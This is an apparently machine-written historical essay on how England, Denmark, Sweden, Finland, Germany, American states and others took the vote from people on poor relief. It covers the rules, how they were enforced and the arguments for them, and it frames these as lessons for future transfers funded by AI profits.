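# Welfare in exchange for political rights: the historical record and its lessons for AI-funded transfers

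## Poor relief, the vote and the rights that could be lost

Poor relief was tax-funded support for people who could not keep themselves. Run by parishes, towns and counties, it was the main form of public welfare in much of Europe and North America before social insurance. From the early nineteenth century to the middle of the twentieth, many states made people who took relief give up rights, often including the vote. Depending on the country and the decade, recipients could also lose personal liberty, property, permission to marry or, when eugenics had official backing, the ability to have children. In *Suffering from Suffrage*, Andersen, Jensen and Rasmussen (2021) call the loss of civil or political rights through a claim for relief "citizenship disqualification" and study it in England, Denmark, Norway and Prussia.

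Receiving poor relief was one of several economic bars to voting. Sangster, Keating and Kristjánsdóttir (2024), in their *Introduction* to the collection *Suffrage, Capital, and Welfare*, list it alongside lack of property, bankruptcy, tax debt and low income, and find such bars both before and after countries adopted what they called universal suffrage. Poor relief differed from the other bars because the authority that took away the vote was also giving the person something they needed to live.

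The same bargain could in principle apply to an AI-funded transfer, meaning a payment, service or asset funded by the profits or output of artificial intelligence. One candidate is a universal basic income, a regular payment to everyone with no means test or work condition. *Redistributive Policies for the Times of Transformative AI* (2026) mentions a version in which a fund invests in AI companies and shares out the returns. In *Controlling the capital after AGI*, Trammell and Ho (2026) warn that artificial general intelligence, roughly AI that can do most of the work people do, might produce immense output and still leave many people with no way to earn a decent living. Like paupers, those people would depend on payments controlled by others, who could again ask for rights in exchange.

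### How parish relief worked

Histories of poor relief usually start with England, which had a compulsory system early. From 1795 to 1834 it also spent a markedly larger share of its national product on relief than the Continent did, according to the economic historian George Boyer. Acts of 1597–98 and 1601 made each parish, the basic unit of local government, responsible for its own poor. An official called the overseer of the poor assessed and collected a local property tax, the poor rate, and paid out the proceeds. The law required overseers to find work for able-bodied adults, apprentice poor children to a trade, and give money to the old and the infirm.

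The vestry, the parish's governing meeting, authorised the overseer's spending and chose which shopkeepers and doctors would supply the poor. Magistrates had authority over both. Any justice of the peace could hear a pauper's appeal against a parish and order relief, as London Lives' *The Poor Law and Charity* explains.

Most help was outdoor relief, meaning money or goods given to people in their own homes. Some received a weekly cash "pension", while others got occasional help with rent, fuel, shoes, medical care or a funeral. Indoor relief meant a place in a workhouse or poorhouse, where the parish expected anyone who was fit enough to do work. From 1723 a parish could refuse relief to an applicant who would not enter the workhouse, but Boyer finds that the vast majority of paupers continued to receive outdoor relief.

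Under the Settlement Act of 1662, each person could claim relief only in their parish of settlement, and a parish could send away a newcomer who looked likely to need relief. Later rules let people gain a new settlement by marriage, by apprenticeship or by working somewhere for more than a year. A wife took her husband's settlement, so a widow who asked for help could be sent to a parish she had never seen.

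The village of East Hoathly in Sussex illustrates the scale of poor relief. The historians Collinge and Falcini, in their *Introduction* to *Providing for the Poor*, follow its accounts from the mid-eighteenth century, when the parish paid regular pensions to six or eight people, mostly elderly or infirm, and gave food, clothes and fuel to a wider circle of families who needed occasional help. Its annual spending on the poor rose from £150 in the year to Easter 1776 to £358 by 1803, when it was permanently supporting 22 adults and 15 children in a population of about 400. The people involved all knew one another, and one overseer in the earlier period, Thomas Turner, was a shopkeeper who also served as churchwarden, briefly kept the school and helped the tax collector.

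The people who paid for relief were also neighbours, since the rate fell on parishioners whose property exceeded some minimum value. Most of it fell on land. In Cumberland in 1822–23, Collinge and Falcini report, land bore £43,503 of a total of £58,540, houses £12,625, and mills and factories only £894. Smaller ratepayers complained that rich traders and large owners escaped their share. Nationally, the cost of relief rose from about 1 percent of GDP in the middle of the eighteenth century to a peak of 2.7 percent in 1818–20.

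It is hard to say whether a claimant had a *right* to relief. The law obliged a parish to relieve its own poor, and Boyer writes that before 1870 a large share of the working class regarded relief as an entitlement. Yet overseers and vestries decided who deserved it, how much they got, in what form and for how long, which left a good deal of room for conditions.

The Poor Law Amendment Act of 1834 grouped parishes into larger unions and pushed relief towards the workhouse, but relief was still funded locally. Municipalities in Scandinavia and Prussia, and towns and counties in the United States, ran their own systems, which also had a local tax, local officials and a list of recipients.

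### Being poor and being a pauper

Although "poor" and "pauper" overlap in everyday English, in law a pauper was a person who received poor relief. Steinfeld (1989), in *Property and Suffrage in the Early American Republic*, finds that the clauses excluding "paupers" from voting in American state constitutions ordinarily used the word in this sense. A labourer who accepted a weekly shilling from the parish was a pauper, while a hungrier neighbour who asked for nothing was poor but not a pauper.

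The royal commission whose report led to the 1834 Act also distinguished poverty from indigence. Its report, which The Victorian Web reproduces in part, defined poverty as having to work for a bare subsistence, and indigence as being unable to work or unable to get a subsistence by working. By these definitions most of the English working class was poor, but the commissioners thought the relief system should not deal with poverty. Only the indigent had a claim to relief, and only those who claimed and received it became paupers.

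Many people who could have claimed poor relief did not. In York in 1900, the social investigator Seebohm Rowntree estimated that 7,230 people were living in primary poverty, meaning their household income could not cover bare physical needs. Boyer compares this with the 3,451 people who received poor relief at any point that year. By then most workers thought relief shameful and went to great lengths to avoid it. These figures cannot show how much of the avoidance came from fear of losing rights and how much from the workhouse or embarrassment, but they do show that the number of people on relief is a poor guide to the number in need.

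Pauperism was also often temporary. From 1840 officials counted recipients on two days a year, 1 January and 1 July, and the average for 1861 was 884,000, or 4.4 percent of the population of England and Wales. The historian Lynn Hollen Lees, whose estimates Boyer uses, put the number who received relief at some time in that year at nearly two million, close to 10 percent. Over any three years, as much as a quarter of the population may have received it. A penalty attached to relief therefore threatened far more people than were on the rolls on any one day, including many who thought of themselves as ordinary workers having a bad winter.

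### Marshall's three kinds of rights

In *Citizenship and Social Class* (1950), the sociologist T. H. Marshall divided citizenship into three parts, and most later writers on the subject use his division or argue with it.

Civil rights are the ones individual freedom requires, such as liberty of the person, free speech, and the right to own property, make contracts and get justice. A woman who sues the man who took her cow is using a civil right, and she relies on the courts to uphold it. Political rights are rights to share in power by holding office or by voting, for example in a parliamentary election. Social rights range from a minimum of economic security to a full share in the life of the society, and include a child's right to a place in a state school. Marshall dated the formative period of civil rights to the eighteenth century, of political rights to the nineteenth and of social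 rights to the twentieth, though he admitted that the last two overlapped.

Poor relief does not fit neatly into that sequence, since it was a sort of social right and much older than the mass franchise. Marshall saw it as a survival from an earlier order. He gave particular weight to the Speenhamland scale of 1795, under which Berkshire magistrates guaranteed households an income that rose with the price of bread and the size of the family. Boyer gives such scales less weight because they typically operated only in years of high food prices. In Marshall's account, the Poor Law reversed course after 1834. From then on, in the words of *Citizenship and Social Class*, the state would help the poor "only if the claimants ceased to be citizens". In exchange for a little relief, paupers gave up their civil right to personal liberty in practice, by entering the workhouse, and lost by law any political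 rights they had.

He saw something similar in the early Factory Acts, which limited working hours for women and children, who did not count as full citizens. The Acts carefully avoided directly limiting the hours of grown men, on the ground that this would interfere with a man's civil right to make his own contract.

The remark somewhat overstates what happened to most paupers. According to Boyer, only 12 to 15 percent of paupers were in workhouses between 1841 and 1871, though the share rose to 35 percent by 1911. Most received relief at home and kept their personal liberty, but the prospect of the workhouse no doubt deterred others from applying.

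The political loss was broader in law, but for a long time it affected few people in practice. By Marshall's own account, fewer than one adult man in five could vote after the Reform Act of 1832, and women could not vote for Parliament until 1918. A farm labourer who went on relief in 1840 usually had no parliamentary vote to lose. The rule began to affect more people as later Reform Acts extended the vote to poorer households that might need parish relief.

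Andersen and colleagues disagree with Marshall more fundamentally, arguing that where state-financed relief existed well before mass democracy, the main effect of widening the suffrage was to cut social spending. One way to cut it was to make people who took relief give up civil and political rights. If they are right, the growth of political rights helped produce the trade that Marshall treated as a stage on the way to the modern welfare state.

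### Four kinds of string

Conditionality means making a benefit depend on the recipient's conduct, status or surrender of a right. Nearly every benefit has some condition, and it helps to distinguish four kinds.

- A test of need asks whether the claimant is poor enough: the British pension of 1908 went to poor people over 70.
- A rule of conduct asks the claimant to do something: under an order of 1842, able-bodied men in some English unions got outdoor relief only if they did the work the union set them.
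- A surrender of a right can last as long as the benefit does: a Swede in long-term poor-relief care in 1921 had no vote while that care continued.
- A loss can outlast the benefit: under Denmark's 1849 constitution, a man who had once taken poor relief could not vote until he had repaid it or the authorities had written it off.

The long dispute over paupers' rights was about people having to give up rights in return for relief, and about how long the loss lasted. Work tests can be harsh, and the line between meeting a condition and losing a right is sometimes blurry. A man who must live in a workhouse to be fed is doing both, since he follows a rule and loses his liberty. But someone subject only to a work test can still vote against the people who set it, a remedy that disenfranchisement removes. The Danish rule went further, because past relief could keep a man from voting years after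 he had found work.

### A short timeline

- 1597–98 and 1601: Parliament obliges English parishes to tax property and relieve their poor.
- 1662: The Settlement Act ties each person's claim to a single parish.
- 1723: Parishes gain the power to refuse relief to anyone who will not enter a workhouse.
- 1792: New Hampshire amends its constitution to exclude paupers from voting. By 1900 fourteen American states exclude either paupers in general or the inmates of poorhouses.
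- 1834: The Poor Law Amendment Act reorganises English relief around unions and workhouses.
- 1849: Denmark's constitution denies the vote to men with unpaid relief behind them.
- 1885: Britain lets people who receive only medical relief keep the vote, as Higginbotham, in *Poor Relief Disfranchisement*, records.
- 1918: Britain stops taking the vote from people on poor relief.
- 1921: Sweden introduces "universal" suffrage but leaves out people in long-term poor-relief care, in practice mostly poor old people in institutions, as the economic historian Fia Sundevall points out.
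- 1934: Iceland gives the vote to most relief recipients, after the disputes that *The Politics, Practices, and Emotions of Suffrage Exclusion in Iceland, 1915-1934* follows as far as the polling station. All fourteen American states still have their exclusions.
- 1948: The National Assistance Act repeals the English poor laws.
- 1953: A new Danish constitution leaves it to ordinary statute how far poor relief should cost a person the vote.
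- 1961: Denmark repeals the last of its rules.

English poor relief was nearly two centuries old when New Hampshire adopted its clause in 1792. Steinfeld notes that some English boroughs had long barred people who took alms from voting in parliamentary elections. But he regards the American clauses as an innovation, because states typically adopted them as they were dropping property qualifications and letting propertyless wage earners vote.

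The last rules that denied the vote to people receiving poor relief were slow to disappear. In the Danish parliament's 1953–54 session, according to its official record, Folketingstidende, one member found it completely unreasonable that a person could lose the vote by accepting support when a criminal sentence no longer had that effect.

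## How relief recipients were barred from voting

Before officials could bar paupers from voting, they had to decide which kinds of help counted as relief, how recently a person must have received it, whether help for a sick wife counted against her husband, and whether repaying the money restored the vote. They also had to find out who had received relief, remove those people from the list of voters and deal with the ones who complained. The rules differed from country to country, and they determined whether a person lost the vote for a year or two or for life.

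### A shoemaker on relief in 1839

The British Reform Act of 1832 gave the vote in parliamentary boroughs, mostly towns, to men who occupied a house, shop or other building with a rental value of at least £10 a year. According to Salmon's *Who could vote?*, a man could not qualify if he had received poor relief or parish alms during the previous year. By 31 July, when each year's registration started, he also had to have held the property for a year and lived in or near the borough for six months. If the parish had a poor rate, the property had to be on its books, and he had to have paid before 20 July all the local taxes due by 6 April. He also owed a one-shilling registration fee.

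Suppose a shoemaker rents a house worth £12 a year and has always paid his rates. In November 1839 he breaks his wrist, and for five weeks the parish gives him three shillings a week. By Christmas he is back at work. On 31 July 1840 he meets every other condition for voting, but he cannot go on that year's register because he received parish relief within the previous twelve months.

That register was in force at the general election of summer 1841, about eighteen months after the parish last paid him. He could get back on the next register by taking no relief in the year to 31 July 1841, but the fifteen shillings he had received would already have kept him from voting in the only general election between those of 1837 and 1847.

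Repaying the fifteen shillings would not have helped, because the Act made no exception for repaid relief. The date did matter. If he had broken his wrist in August 1840, the relief would have fallen in the next qualifying year and counted against him in the next register.

Few £10 householders can have needed parish relief, but the ban also covered men who voted in boroughs under older rules, some of whom could be much poorer. Potwallopers, for example, could vote in certain boroughs because they were householders with somewhere to boil their own pots, and the Act let existing ones keep the vote for life. County voters came under the ban in 1867.

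### What counted as relief

The 1832 wording had at least one effect that Parliament did not intend. Salmon notes that a man could lose his vote for accepting almost any charity or public aid, including a free vaccination. Parliament did not exempt medical relief until 1885.

Pay for parish work could also disqualify a man from voting. During a lock-out in the South Wales coalfield in 1875, men around Merthyr broke stones for the parish for pay. In March 1876 their MP, Henry Richard, told the Commons that several hundred of them had then lost their place on the register, according to Hansard, the parliamentary record. He asked whether pay for work done was really "parochial relief or other alms". The Home Secretary, Assheton Cross, replied that he had no jurisdiction. He said the question was one for the revising barrister, a lawyer who reviewed the voters' lists each year, and that nobody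 had appealed against the barrister's decision.

Stone-breaking was a work test for relief, and the pay for it came out of the poor rate. The men still had a fair point in everyday terms, since they had worked for their money.

New Jersey's 1844 constitution barred paupers from voting but did not define the word "pauper". McCormick (1947), in *Suffrage and the Constitution*, recounts how the delegates who wrote it argued over the meaning. Justice Hornblower thought the word covered anyone who received public money or charity, inside the poorhouse or out, while others mainly had poorhouse inmates in mind. The delegates first voted to drop paupers from the list of people who could not vote, then restored them by 36 votes to 14. A century later, McCormick knew of no New Jersey court that had defined the word for voting purposes. A state attorney general had given the opinion that it included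 everyone dependent on poor funds, which was Hornblower's reading or close to it. But a court allowed one old man to vote although his only home was the county almshouse, because he had spent a year or two living with and working for farmers in the township.

Finland's parliamentary reform of 1906 gave the vote to women and men aged 24 and over, but excluded anyone who received poor relief for themselves, unless the aid was only occasional. Harjula (2010) explains in *Köyhä, kelvoton, kansalainen?* that no statute defined "occasional". Gustav Adolf Helsingius, an inspector of poor relief, argued in 1917 that regular relief meant monthly or quarterly payments over more than a year, and that everything else was occasional. He complained that municipalities sometimes got this wrong. According to the official relief statistics, the distinction depended entirely on the personal views of whoever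 filled in the local returns.

Some officials seem to have ignored the distinction. One person from Varpaisjärvi, a rural municipality, remembered that the local men in charge denied the vote to everyone who had received help, even temporarily. When this person came to vote, the men said there was "water in the shoe" and refused to allow it. This account was recorded long afterwards, but Harjula finds other signs that the practice was inconsistent well into the 1920s.

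Japan's 1925 election law had a broader exclusion than any of these. It dropped the tax qualification and gave the vote to men of 25 and over, but excluded those who, because of poverty, received public or private aid for their living. A man could therefore lose the vote for accepting help from a charity as well as from the town hall.

### Help for a wife or child

A British voter could lose the vote because of relief given to his family. Section 56 of the Poor Law Amendment Act of 1834 treated anything the authorities gave to a wife as relief to her husband, and help for a child under sixteen as relief to the father, unless the child was blind or deaf and dumb. Parish help for a sick wife could therefore keep a healthy man off the electoral register.

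This was still the law in 1911, when an MP asked about old couples in which the husband drew the new state pension and the wife needed poor relief. John Burns, the minister in charge of the poor law, said that such "constructive relief" would no doubt disfranchise the husband, and he would not promise to change the law (Hansard 1911). Relief given solely for a husband did not disqualify his wife, but this made little difference to her because married women outside London could not vote in county or municipal elections, and no woman could vote for Parliament.

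Finland's rule was more lenient on paper, because people lost the vote only over relief they received for themselves. A minority on the committee that drafted the 1906 reform had wanted to count help for a spouse or young children as well, and Sweden adopted a rule of that kind in 1909. The Finnish Senate, which then heard the final appeals, restored the vote to a mother whose husband and children had received relief but who had received none herself. It did the same for a farmhand who supported himself but whose children had been on relief for a couple of years.

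Local boards kept making the same mistake. Clerks often entered a family's relief under the husband's name, so it looked as if he had received it for himself. Harjula cites a man who nursed his mentally ill wife at home with a little help from the municipality and lost his vote because the poor-relief board had recorded the money under his name. Members of parliament later said such wrongful exclusions had been quite common during the 1930s slump.

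It was unclear who had to prove what the money was for. In 1909 the Senate said voters had to show that they had not received relief, while Parliament's law committee thought the local election board should find out. The Senate's position was hard on people in households that shared one relief payment, since the only written evidence was usually the entry in the municipality's books.

### How long the loss lasted

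The rules varied most in what a person had to do to get the vote back.

| Place and year | What cost a person the vote | How the vote came back |
|---|---|---|
| New Hampshire, 1792 | Being a pauper | Ceasing to be one |
| British boroughs, 1832 | Relief or alms in the year to 31 July | A full qualifying year without relief |
| Denmark, 1849 | Any relief, past or present, still unpaid | Repayment, or a decision to write it off |
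| Germany, 1869 | Public relief now or in the year before the election | A year without relief |
| Finland, 1906 | Relief for oneself, unless only occasional | An end to regular relief |
| Sweden, 1909 | Unpaid debt for relief | Repayment |
| Iceland, 1915 | Unpaid debt for relief | Settling the debt |
| Sweden, 1921 | Long-term support in poor-relief care | Leaving that care |
| Japan, 1925 | Public or private aid because of poverty | An end to the aid |

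Norway's 1898 reform gave the vote to men aged 25 and over but suspended it for those on poor relief.

A time limit has the advantage of ending automatically. Once the British shoemaker had gone a full qualifying year without help, no official had to forgive him anything. A debt rule was hardest on the poorest people, because whatever drove them to ask for relief usually also kept them from repaying it. Someone out of work for one winter might clear the debt in a few years, but a widow with small children probably never would.

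Denmark had the best-known debt rule. The constitution of 1915 gave the vote to women and servants but kept the voting ban on anyone with past or present poor-law support "which has not been either remitted or repaid", as translated in Petersen's *1915 Constitution*. The authorities could therefore restore or withhold a poor person's vote by deciding whether to cancel a debt they were unlikely ever to collect.

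In Denmark, past relief could also keep an immigrant from becoming a citizen. Petersen describes a Swedish worker who had settled in Denmark, married a Danish woman, had children and held a steady job. The city of Copenhagen supported his application for citizenship, but by 1913 the authorities had turned it down several times because he had once received a small sum in public support years earlier. They thought he needed a few more years to become worthy of it.

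Germany's electoral law of 1869, written for the North German Confederation and later adopted by the Empire, resembled the British rule but counted the year back from the election. Under this law, a worker could lose his vote because the municipality had paid a hospital bill. In 1909 the Reichstag narrowed the definition of relief to exclude medical help, institutional care for a disabled relative, support for a child's upbringing or training, one-off payments in a sudden emergency, and any relief that the recipient had repaid.

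After New Hampshire, the next state to bar relief recipients from voting was South Carolina, in 1810. Maine followed in 1819 and Massachusetts two years later. Virginia did the same in 1829 and Delaware in 1831, and both Rhode Island and New Jersey joined them in the early 1840s. Steinfeld adds Louisiana, Texas, West Virginia, Missouri and Oklahoma, some of which excluded only people living in poorhouses. The fourteenth state in his count appears to be Pennsylvania. Oklahoma did not become a state until 1907, so the number in 1900 was probably thirteen.

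In 1877 Pennsylvania's Supreme Court held, in a ruling on residence, that poorhouse inmates could not vote in the district where the poorhouse stood. They generally could not go home to vote either, and the court accepted that its ruling deprived them, "for the time", of the vote. Inmates in Finland faced a similar obstacle because they had to appear at a polling station on election day. Harjula finds that this requirement kept many people in municipal homes from voting even after the law allowed them to.

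### Sweden's change of target

Within about a decade, Sweden replaced its rules for denying people the vote with rules that did so on quite different grounds. Sundevall (2022) traces the change in *Fattigvård och rösträtt*.

Relief was legally a loan, and the 1909 rule took the vote only from recipients who had not repaid it. The rule applied to elections to the second chamber of parliament between 1911 and 1920 and excluded an average of just over 40,000 people per election. Local elections did not need such a rule until 1918, because the income and tax requirements for voting already excluded people on relief.

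When Sweden extended the vote to women and to poorer men, its politicians also wanted a fairer rule for barring relief recipients from voting. They tried to separate people who had become poor through no fault of their own, such as the old, the sick and the unemployed, from those they considered lazy or careless with money, but found no satisfactory way for officials to tell them apart. They based the rule on the type of support instead, excluding anyone the public poor-relief system had taken into its care for lasting support. The rule took effect in local elections in 1919 and in elections to the second chamber in 1921.

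Officials found the new wording unclear, and Sundevall cites guidance from as late as 1938 on how to apply it. Under that guidance, the rule covered people who lived in a municipal poor-relief institution and received their keep there over a long period. Municipal old-age homes legally counted as poor-relief institutions, so most of those who lost the vote were their elderly residents.

In some ways this rule was much milder. A factory worker who had taken relief in a bad year and still owed the money could now vote. But an old woman who had never owed the parish anything could lose her vote by moving into the old-age home when she could no longer manage alone. Unlike the debtor, who could in theory repay the money, she had no realistic way to regain her vote.

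Sundevall finds that the new rule took the vote from about as many people as the old one had. Because the electorate had more than doubled, the share excluded fell by more than half. The ban lasted until 1945, so Sundevall remarks that Sweden, which celebrated a hundred years of universal suffrage in 2021, may have to celebrate again in 2045.

Finland went in the same direction in 1928. From then on the ban covered people who lived entirely on poor relief in a municipal home or similar institution, or as a *vuosihoidokki*, roughly a "year boarder". The last term was unclear. Some lawyers took it to cover anyone supported for a year or more, while others thought it meant only people whom the municipality boarded out in private homes. In 1936 the Supreme Administrative Court took the narrower view and allowed a couple to vote in local elections, although they lived in a house the municipality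 had built for poor families and got continuing help with rent, food and medical care.

The change still left some people outside institutions without the vote. The poor law of 1922 placed people under the guardianship of the poor-relief board if the municipality had taken them fully into its care, probably for the rest of their lives. Guardianship was a separate ground for losing the vote, so some Finns were now excluded on two grounds.

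### Lists, gaps and wrongful removals

To enforce any of these rules, the people who drew up the voters' list needed to know who had received relief. In England, parish overseers prepared the list. As long as they also paid out relief, overseers in a small parish would have known the recipients' names without looking them up. But after 1834, clerks working for the new unions' elected boards of guardians held the relief records.

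In March 1875 an MP named Cartwright complained in the Commons that many disqualified men were still on the register because it was so hard to find out who they were. According to Hansard, George Sclater-Booth, the minister responsible, replied that the guardians' clerks made up their lists of relief recipients twice a year, to Lady Day (25 March) and Michaelmas (29 September). The qualifying year for voters ended on 31 July, two months before the Michaelmas list closed. At that point the overseers had no list of the men who had first gone on relief since Lady Day.

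Sclater-Booth suggested that the clerks could supply an extra list for those months if the overseers asked for one and paid a reasonable fee. That would have closed the gap only where overseers did so. Neither man gave a figure for how many disqualified men voted in this way, so the number is unknown, but Cartwright evidently thought it was large enough to raise in Parliament. The shoemaker relieved in November would have been on the Lady Day list, so he was less likely to keep his vote than a man who broke his wrist in June, although the law treated them alike.

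In New Jersey the rule may have had even less effect. McCormick reports that at legislative hearings in 1944, witnesses who wanted to delete the word "paupers" from the constitution said the ban had made little difference. They objected to it because during the Depression, when relief rolls grew very large, the legislature had considered using it to take the vote from people on public relief.

Faulty records could also keep people who were entitled to vote from doing so. In Finland an election board drew up the list of voters. In the countryside the board consisted of five local voters appointed by the municipal board, and in towns the magistrates filled this role. A police official or town prosecutor attended, and the parish clergy supplied information. The board struck out people who had no right to vote and added eligible people who were missing. Anyone in the district could request a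 correction in writing before a deadline. The Senate's justice department made the final decision until 1918, and the Supreme Administrative Court did so afterwards.

The appeal procedure was decent for people who could use it, but appeals had to be in writing, and Harjula notes that about 30 percent of Finnish adults could not write in the early 1920s. Appealing also meant challenging a decision by locally powerful men, who would perhaps also decide on the next application for relief. Harjula suspects that some boards deliberately exploited these obstacles, especially after the civil war of 1918, though the evidence for that is weaker than the evidence for ordinary confusion.

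Some voters appealed. Harjula, in *Kelvoton valtiokansalaiseksi?*, finds that petitions about the right to vote, on all grounds, rose from 64 in 1907 to more than a thousand in 1908. *The Politics, Practices, and Emotions of Suffrage Exclusion in Iceland, 1915-1934* traces similar disputes through voting registers, poor-relief records and the testimony of people who had lost the vote.

### Who lost the vote in Finland

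Finland has unusually good data, partly because it gave women the vote early and partly because its statistical office published detailed election reports. According to Tilastollinen päätoimisto's *Eduskuntavaalit vuonna 1911* (1911), church records showed 1,552,345 people of voting age at the start of that year, and 1,350,058 people had the right to vote. The remaining 202,287, or 13 percent, did not.

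The true number was lower. The statisticians warned that church records overstated the population, listing about 118,000 more people of all ages than the tax registers did. Those without the vote also included people in tax arrears, under guardianship, in bankruptcy or convicted of certain crimes. Harjula estimates that unpaid taxes and poor relief together excluded at least 140,000 people. Just over 30,000 people of voting age were on regular relief in 1907, so most of the 140,000 must have lost the vote over unpaid taxes.

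Poor relief therefore excluded something like 2 percent of Finns of voting age, assuming that officials removed nearly everyone on regular relief and not too many others. National statistics gave only totals, so Einiö, Wass and colleagues (2018), in *Exclusion du droit de vote des bénéficiaires de l’aide sociale en Finlande*, estimated how the chance of losing the vote through poor relief varied with age and sex in the 1911 election. They compared individual records of more than 19,000 relief recipients in two provinces with the population registers for the same provinces. Women were overrepresented among those who lost the vote this way, and old people even more so.

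Poor relief clearly worked against women, even though men were more likely to lack the vote when all grounds are counted together. According to official figures for 1911, 89.1 percent of women of voting age on the church books could vote, against 84.7 percent of men. Some of that difference may come from men who had emigrated but were still on the books. The wording of the 1906 law made no distinction between the sexes. The effect came from who needed relief, and in a country without old-age or disability insurance, that meant above all people who could no longer work.

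Disabled people also noticed the effect. In 1914 Social Democratic members of the Finnish parliament proposed a kind of disability pension, and *Sokeain Viesti*, a magazine for blind people, thanked them warmly. The magazine wrote that they could not be doing it for votes, since hardly any blind people could vote. That was probably an exaggeration, at least as far as poor relief was concerned. According to Harjula's figures for the 1930s, about a fifth of blind and physically disabled people were on relief, compared with 4 or 5 percent of the whole population.

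## The arguments for taking away the vote

Defenders of these bans mostly argued either that people on relief could not vote freely, or that people who paid nothing towards public spending should not help decide it. Serious thinkers held both views, but in their original form both arguments would also have excluded many people who never received parish relief.

### Dependence and undue influence

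The English jurist William Blackstone, whose *Commentaries on the Laws of England* (1765) Americans often cited, defended property qualifications as a protection for liberty. He thought very poor people had no will of their own, so if they could vote, some richer person would control their votes. On this view, a landlord with forty dependent tenants would control forty-one votes and his independent neighbour only one, and excluding the tenants would make the two men equal again.

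John Adams, the future president, made nearly the same case in a letter of May 1776, writing that most men without property "talk and vote as they are directed by some man of property". Joseph Priestley, though a radical, also thought that giving votes to extremely dependent people might only give more votes to those they depended on.

Steinfeld, who quotes all three men, finds that they were describing real conditions of their time. In New York's Mohawk District in 1773, at least 400 men could vote in an election for constables. Fourteen turned up, all closely tied to the area's chief landowner, and they all voted for the same five candidates. In seventeenth-century Springfield, Massachusetts, nearly half the men depended on one landowner, John Pynchon. Men who owed him rent or needed him for work were unlikely to oppose him in the town meeting.

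Blackstone conceded that if everyone could be expected to vote freely, every member of the community should have a vote, however poor. His case therefore rested on the factual claim that poor people could not be expected to vote freely, and anything that allowed them to do so would undermine it. His reasoning also applied to labourers and tenants, not just paupers.

### A new line between wage earners and paupers

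Steinfeld argues that the American pauper bans drew a new line between two groups of men without property, rather than carrying over the old property qualifications. Under most colonies' rules, neither a day labourer nor a poorhouse inmate could vote, because neither owned property, so no law needed to mention paupers. When states began to drop those rules, reformers had to explain why a man without property could be trusted to vote, even though nearly everyone, including most of the reformers, still believed that a man's independence came from property.

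Virginia's constitutional convention of 1829–30 debated at length who should vote. The state still required voters to own either 25 acres with a small house or 50 acres of unsettled land. Reformers appealed to the principle that all men are by nature equally free and independent. Their opponents asked why, in that case, women, children and paupers should not vote too.

Some reformers answered only that everybody agreed on those exceptions. Others proposed a different test of independence, based on whether a man had legal control of himself. A wage earner passed because he had made a contract and could leave. Wives and children failed because they were under the legal authority of a husband or father, and paupers failed because they owed their labour to the town that supported them. Massachusetts's highest court said in 1833 that the town had to support the pauper and the pauper had to work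 for the town until the support ended.

The reformers also argued that the old test, applied consistently, would disqualify many landowners. One Virginian said that if a landlord's hold over a tenant made the tenant unfit to vote, a creditor's hold over a landowner should do the same, and he reckoned that at least half of the state's landowning voters were in debt. Factory workers were a harder case. Josiah Quincy, who defended the property qualification in Massachusetts in 1820, had warned that a single factory owner might one day send as many as eight hundred dependent workers to the polls. Reformers needed a definition of independence that even those workers could meet, and they drew it by contrasting workers with paupers. In Steinfeld's interpretation, the ideas of the "independent" wage earner and the "dependent" pauper emerged together, each defined in contrast to the other.

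People who received relief and people who supported themselves were often the same people at different times of the year. In 1877 the Massachusetts legislature nearly passed a bill to take the vote from anyone who had received relief in the previous twelve months. Charles T. Russell Jr., a lawyer, published a pamphlet against it, pointing out that the depression had recently put thousands of people out of work. He argued that if legislators could count those people as "paupers", they could do the same to anyone worth less than $200 and so bring back the property qualification. In 1878 the state's highest court agreed that a man who could support himself and had found work was no longer a pauper. The ruling protected people who had recovered, but current recipients still could not vote.

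Steinfeld draws mainly on the debates in Virginia and Massachusetts, with support from Delaware and New Jersey, all four of which barred paupers from voting. Vermont, Kentucky, Indiana, Illinois and several other states gave the vote to white men without barring paupers, so enfranchising wage earners did not strictly require excluding them. Still, something similar happened in Germany, where liberals at the constitutional convention of 1849 first proposed to exclude servants, factory workers and farmhands along with relief recipients. The final version let the workers vote but still excluded relief recipients.

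### Testing the independence argument

The secret ballot is the obvious remedy for undue influence, because an overseer who cannot see how a pauper votes cannot punish him for it. Britain introduced the secret ballot in 1872 but kept its pauper ban until 1918, so the ban remained for 46 years after the conditions Blackstone had given as its reason were gone.

Secrecy can fail. Many artisans in late colonial New York City voted as their patrons wished even when the ballot was secret, because it was hard to hide their politics from a patron. The master of a poorhouse might also decide which inmates got to the polling station. Exclusion stops the master from controlling inmates' votes, but it also silences the people it is meant to protect. Better secrecy, penalties for intimidation and help in reaching the polls would deal with these problems with less harm, because inmates and other dependent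 people would keep their votes.

The version based on legal control is also circular. Towns had a right to paupers' labour only because the law gave them one. Legislators then cited that subjection as the reason paupers should have no say over the law.

States also applied the test inconsistently. Delaware's convention of 1831 excluded soldiers of the US armed forces stationed there because they too were under orders, but it refused to exclude servants, because some of them had chosen to work for others. Sweden let conscripts vote, although they had much less control over their own lives than people in poor-relief care. Sundevall points out that from 1911 to 1922 a Swedish man could lose his vote for failing to do his military service.

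### A guardianship that no longer existed

Sweden also changed its reasons for excluding relief recipients. In 1909, legislators barred people with unpaid relief debts from voting, arguing mainly that citizens earned political rights by supporting themselves, repaying what they owed and paying tax. In the reforms of 1918–21, they switched to excluding people in long-term care, mostly on the grounds that those people lacked independence.

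Their argument would have had some basis under the poor-relief ordinance of 1871, which gave local boards *målsmansrätt*, a guardian's authority over recipients that resembled the guardianship of adults declared legally incompetent. But the Poor Relief Act of 1918, in force from 1919, abolished this authority over adults. Sundevall therefore suggests that legislators based the new voting ban on a power that no longer existed when "universal" suffrage took effect.

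Recipients were still dependent in some ways. Boards could force able-bodied recipients to work and could seize the property of people they supported permanently. Anyone who broke an institution's rules risked getting less food or losing some freedoms. Sundevall finds that this fell well short of guardianship. That seems right as a matter of law, though the distinction may have mattered little to an old woman threatened with smaller meals.

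The committee that designed the ban wrote in 1918 that living in a poor-relief institution undeniably involved some loss of independence, but admitted that this might not be a strong enough reason to take away the vote. In the end it appealed to public opinion. As far as it knew, nobody had proposed abolishing the ban completely, and doing so would seem alien to many Swedes' sense of what was right. Sundevall thinks the older idea that people had to earn the vote may still have influenced the arguments about independence. This is hard to prove, but the committee's doubts make it believable.

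### Spending other people's money

John Stuart Mill gave the best-known version of the contribution argument in chapter 8 of *Considerations on Representative Government* (1861). He wrote that people who pay no tax have every reason to vote for lavish spending and no reason to economise, so only people who pay something should elect the assembly that sets taxes. He also wanted to exclude anyone receiving parish relief, because he thought a person who could not live by his own labour had no claim to help himself to other people's money. He suggested that applicants for the vote should have been off relief for five years, whereas British law required only one year in the boroughs.

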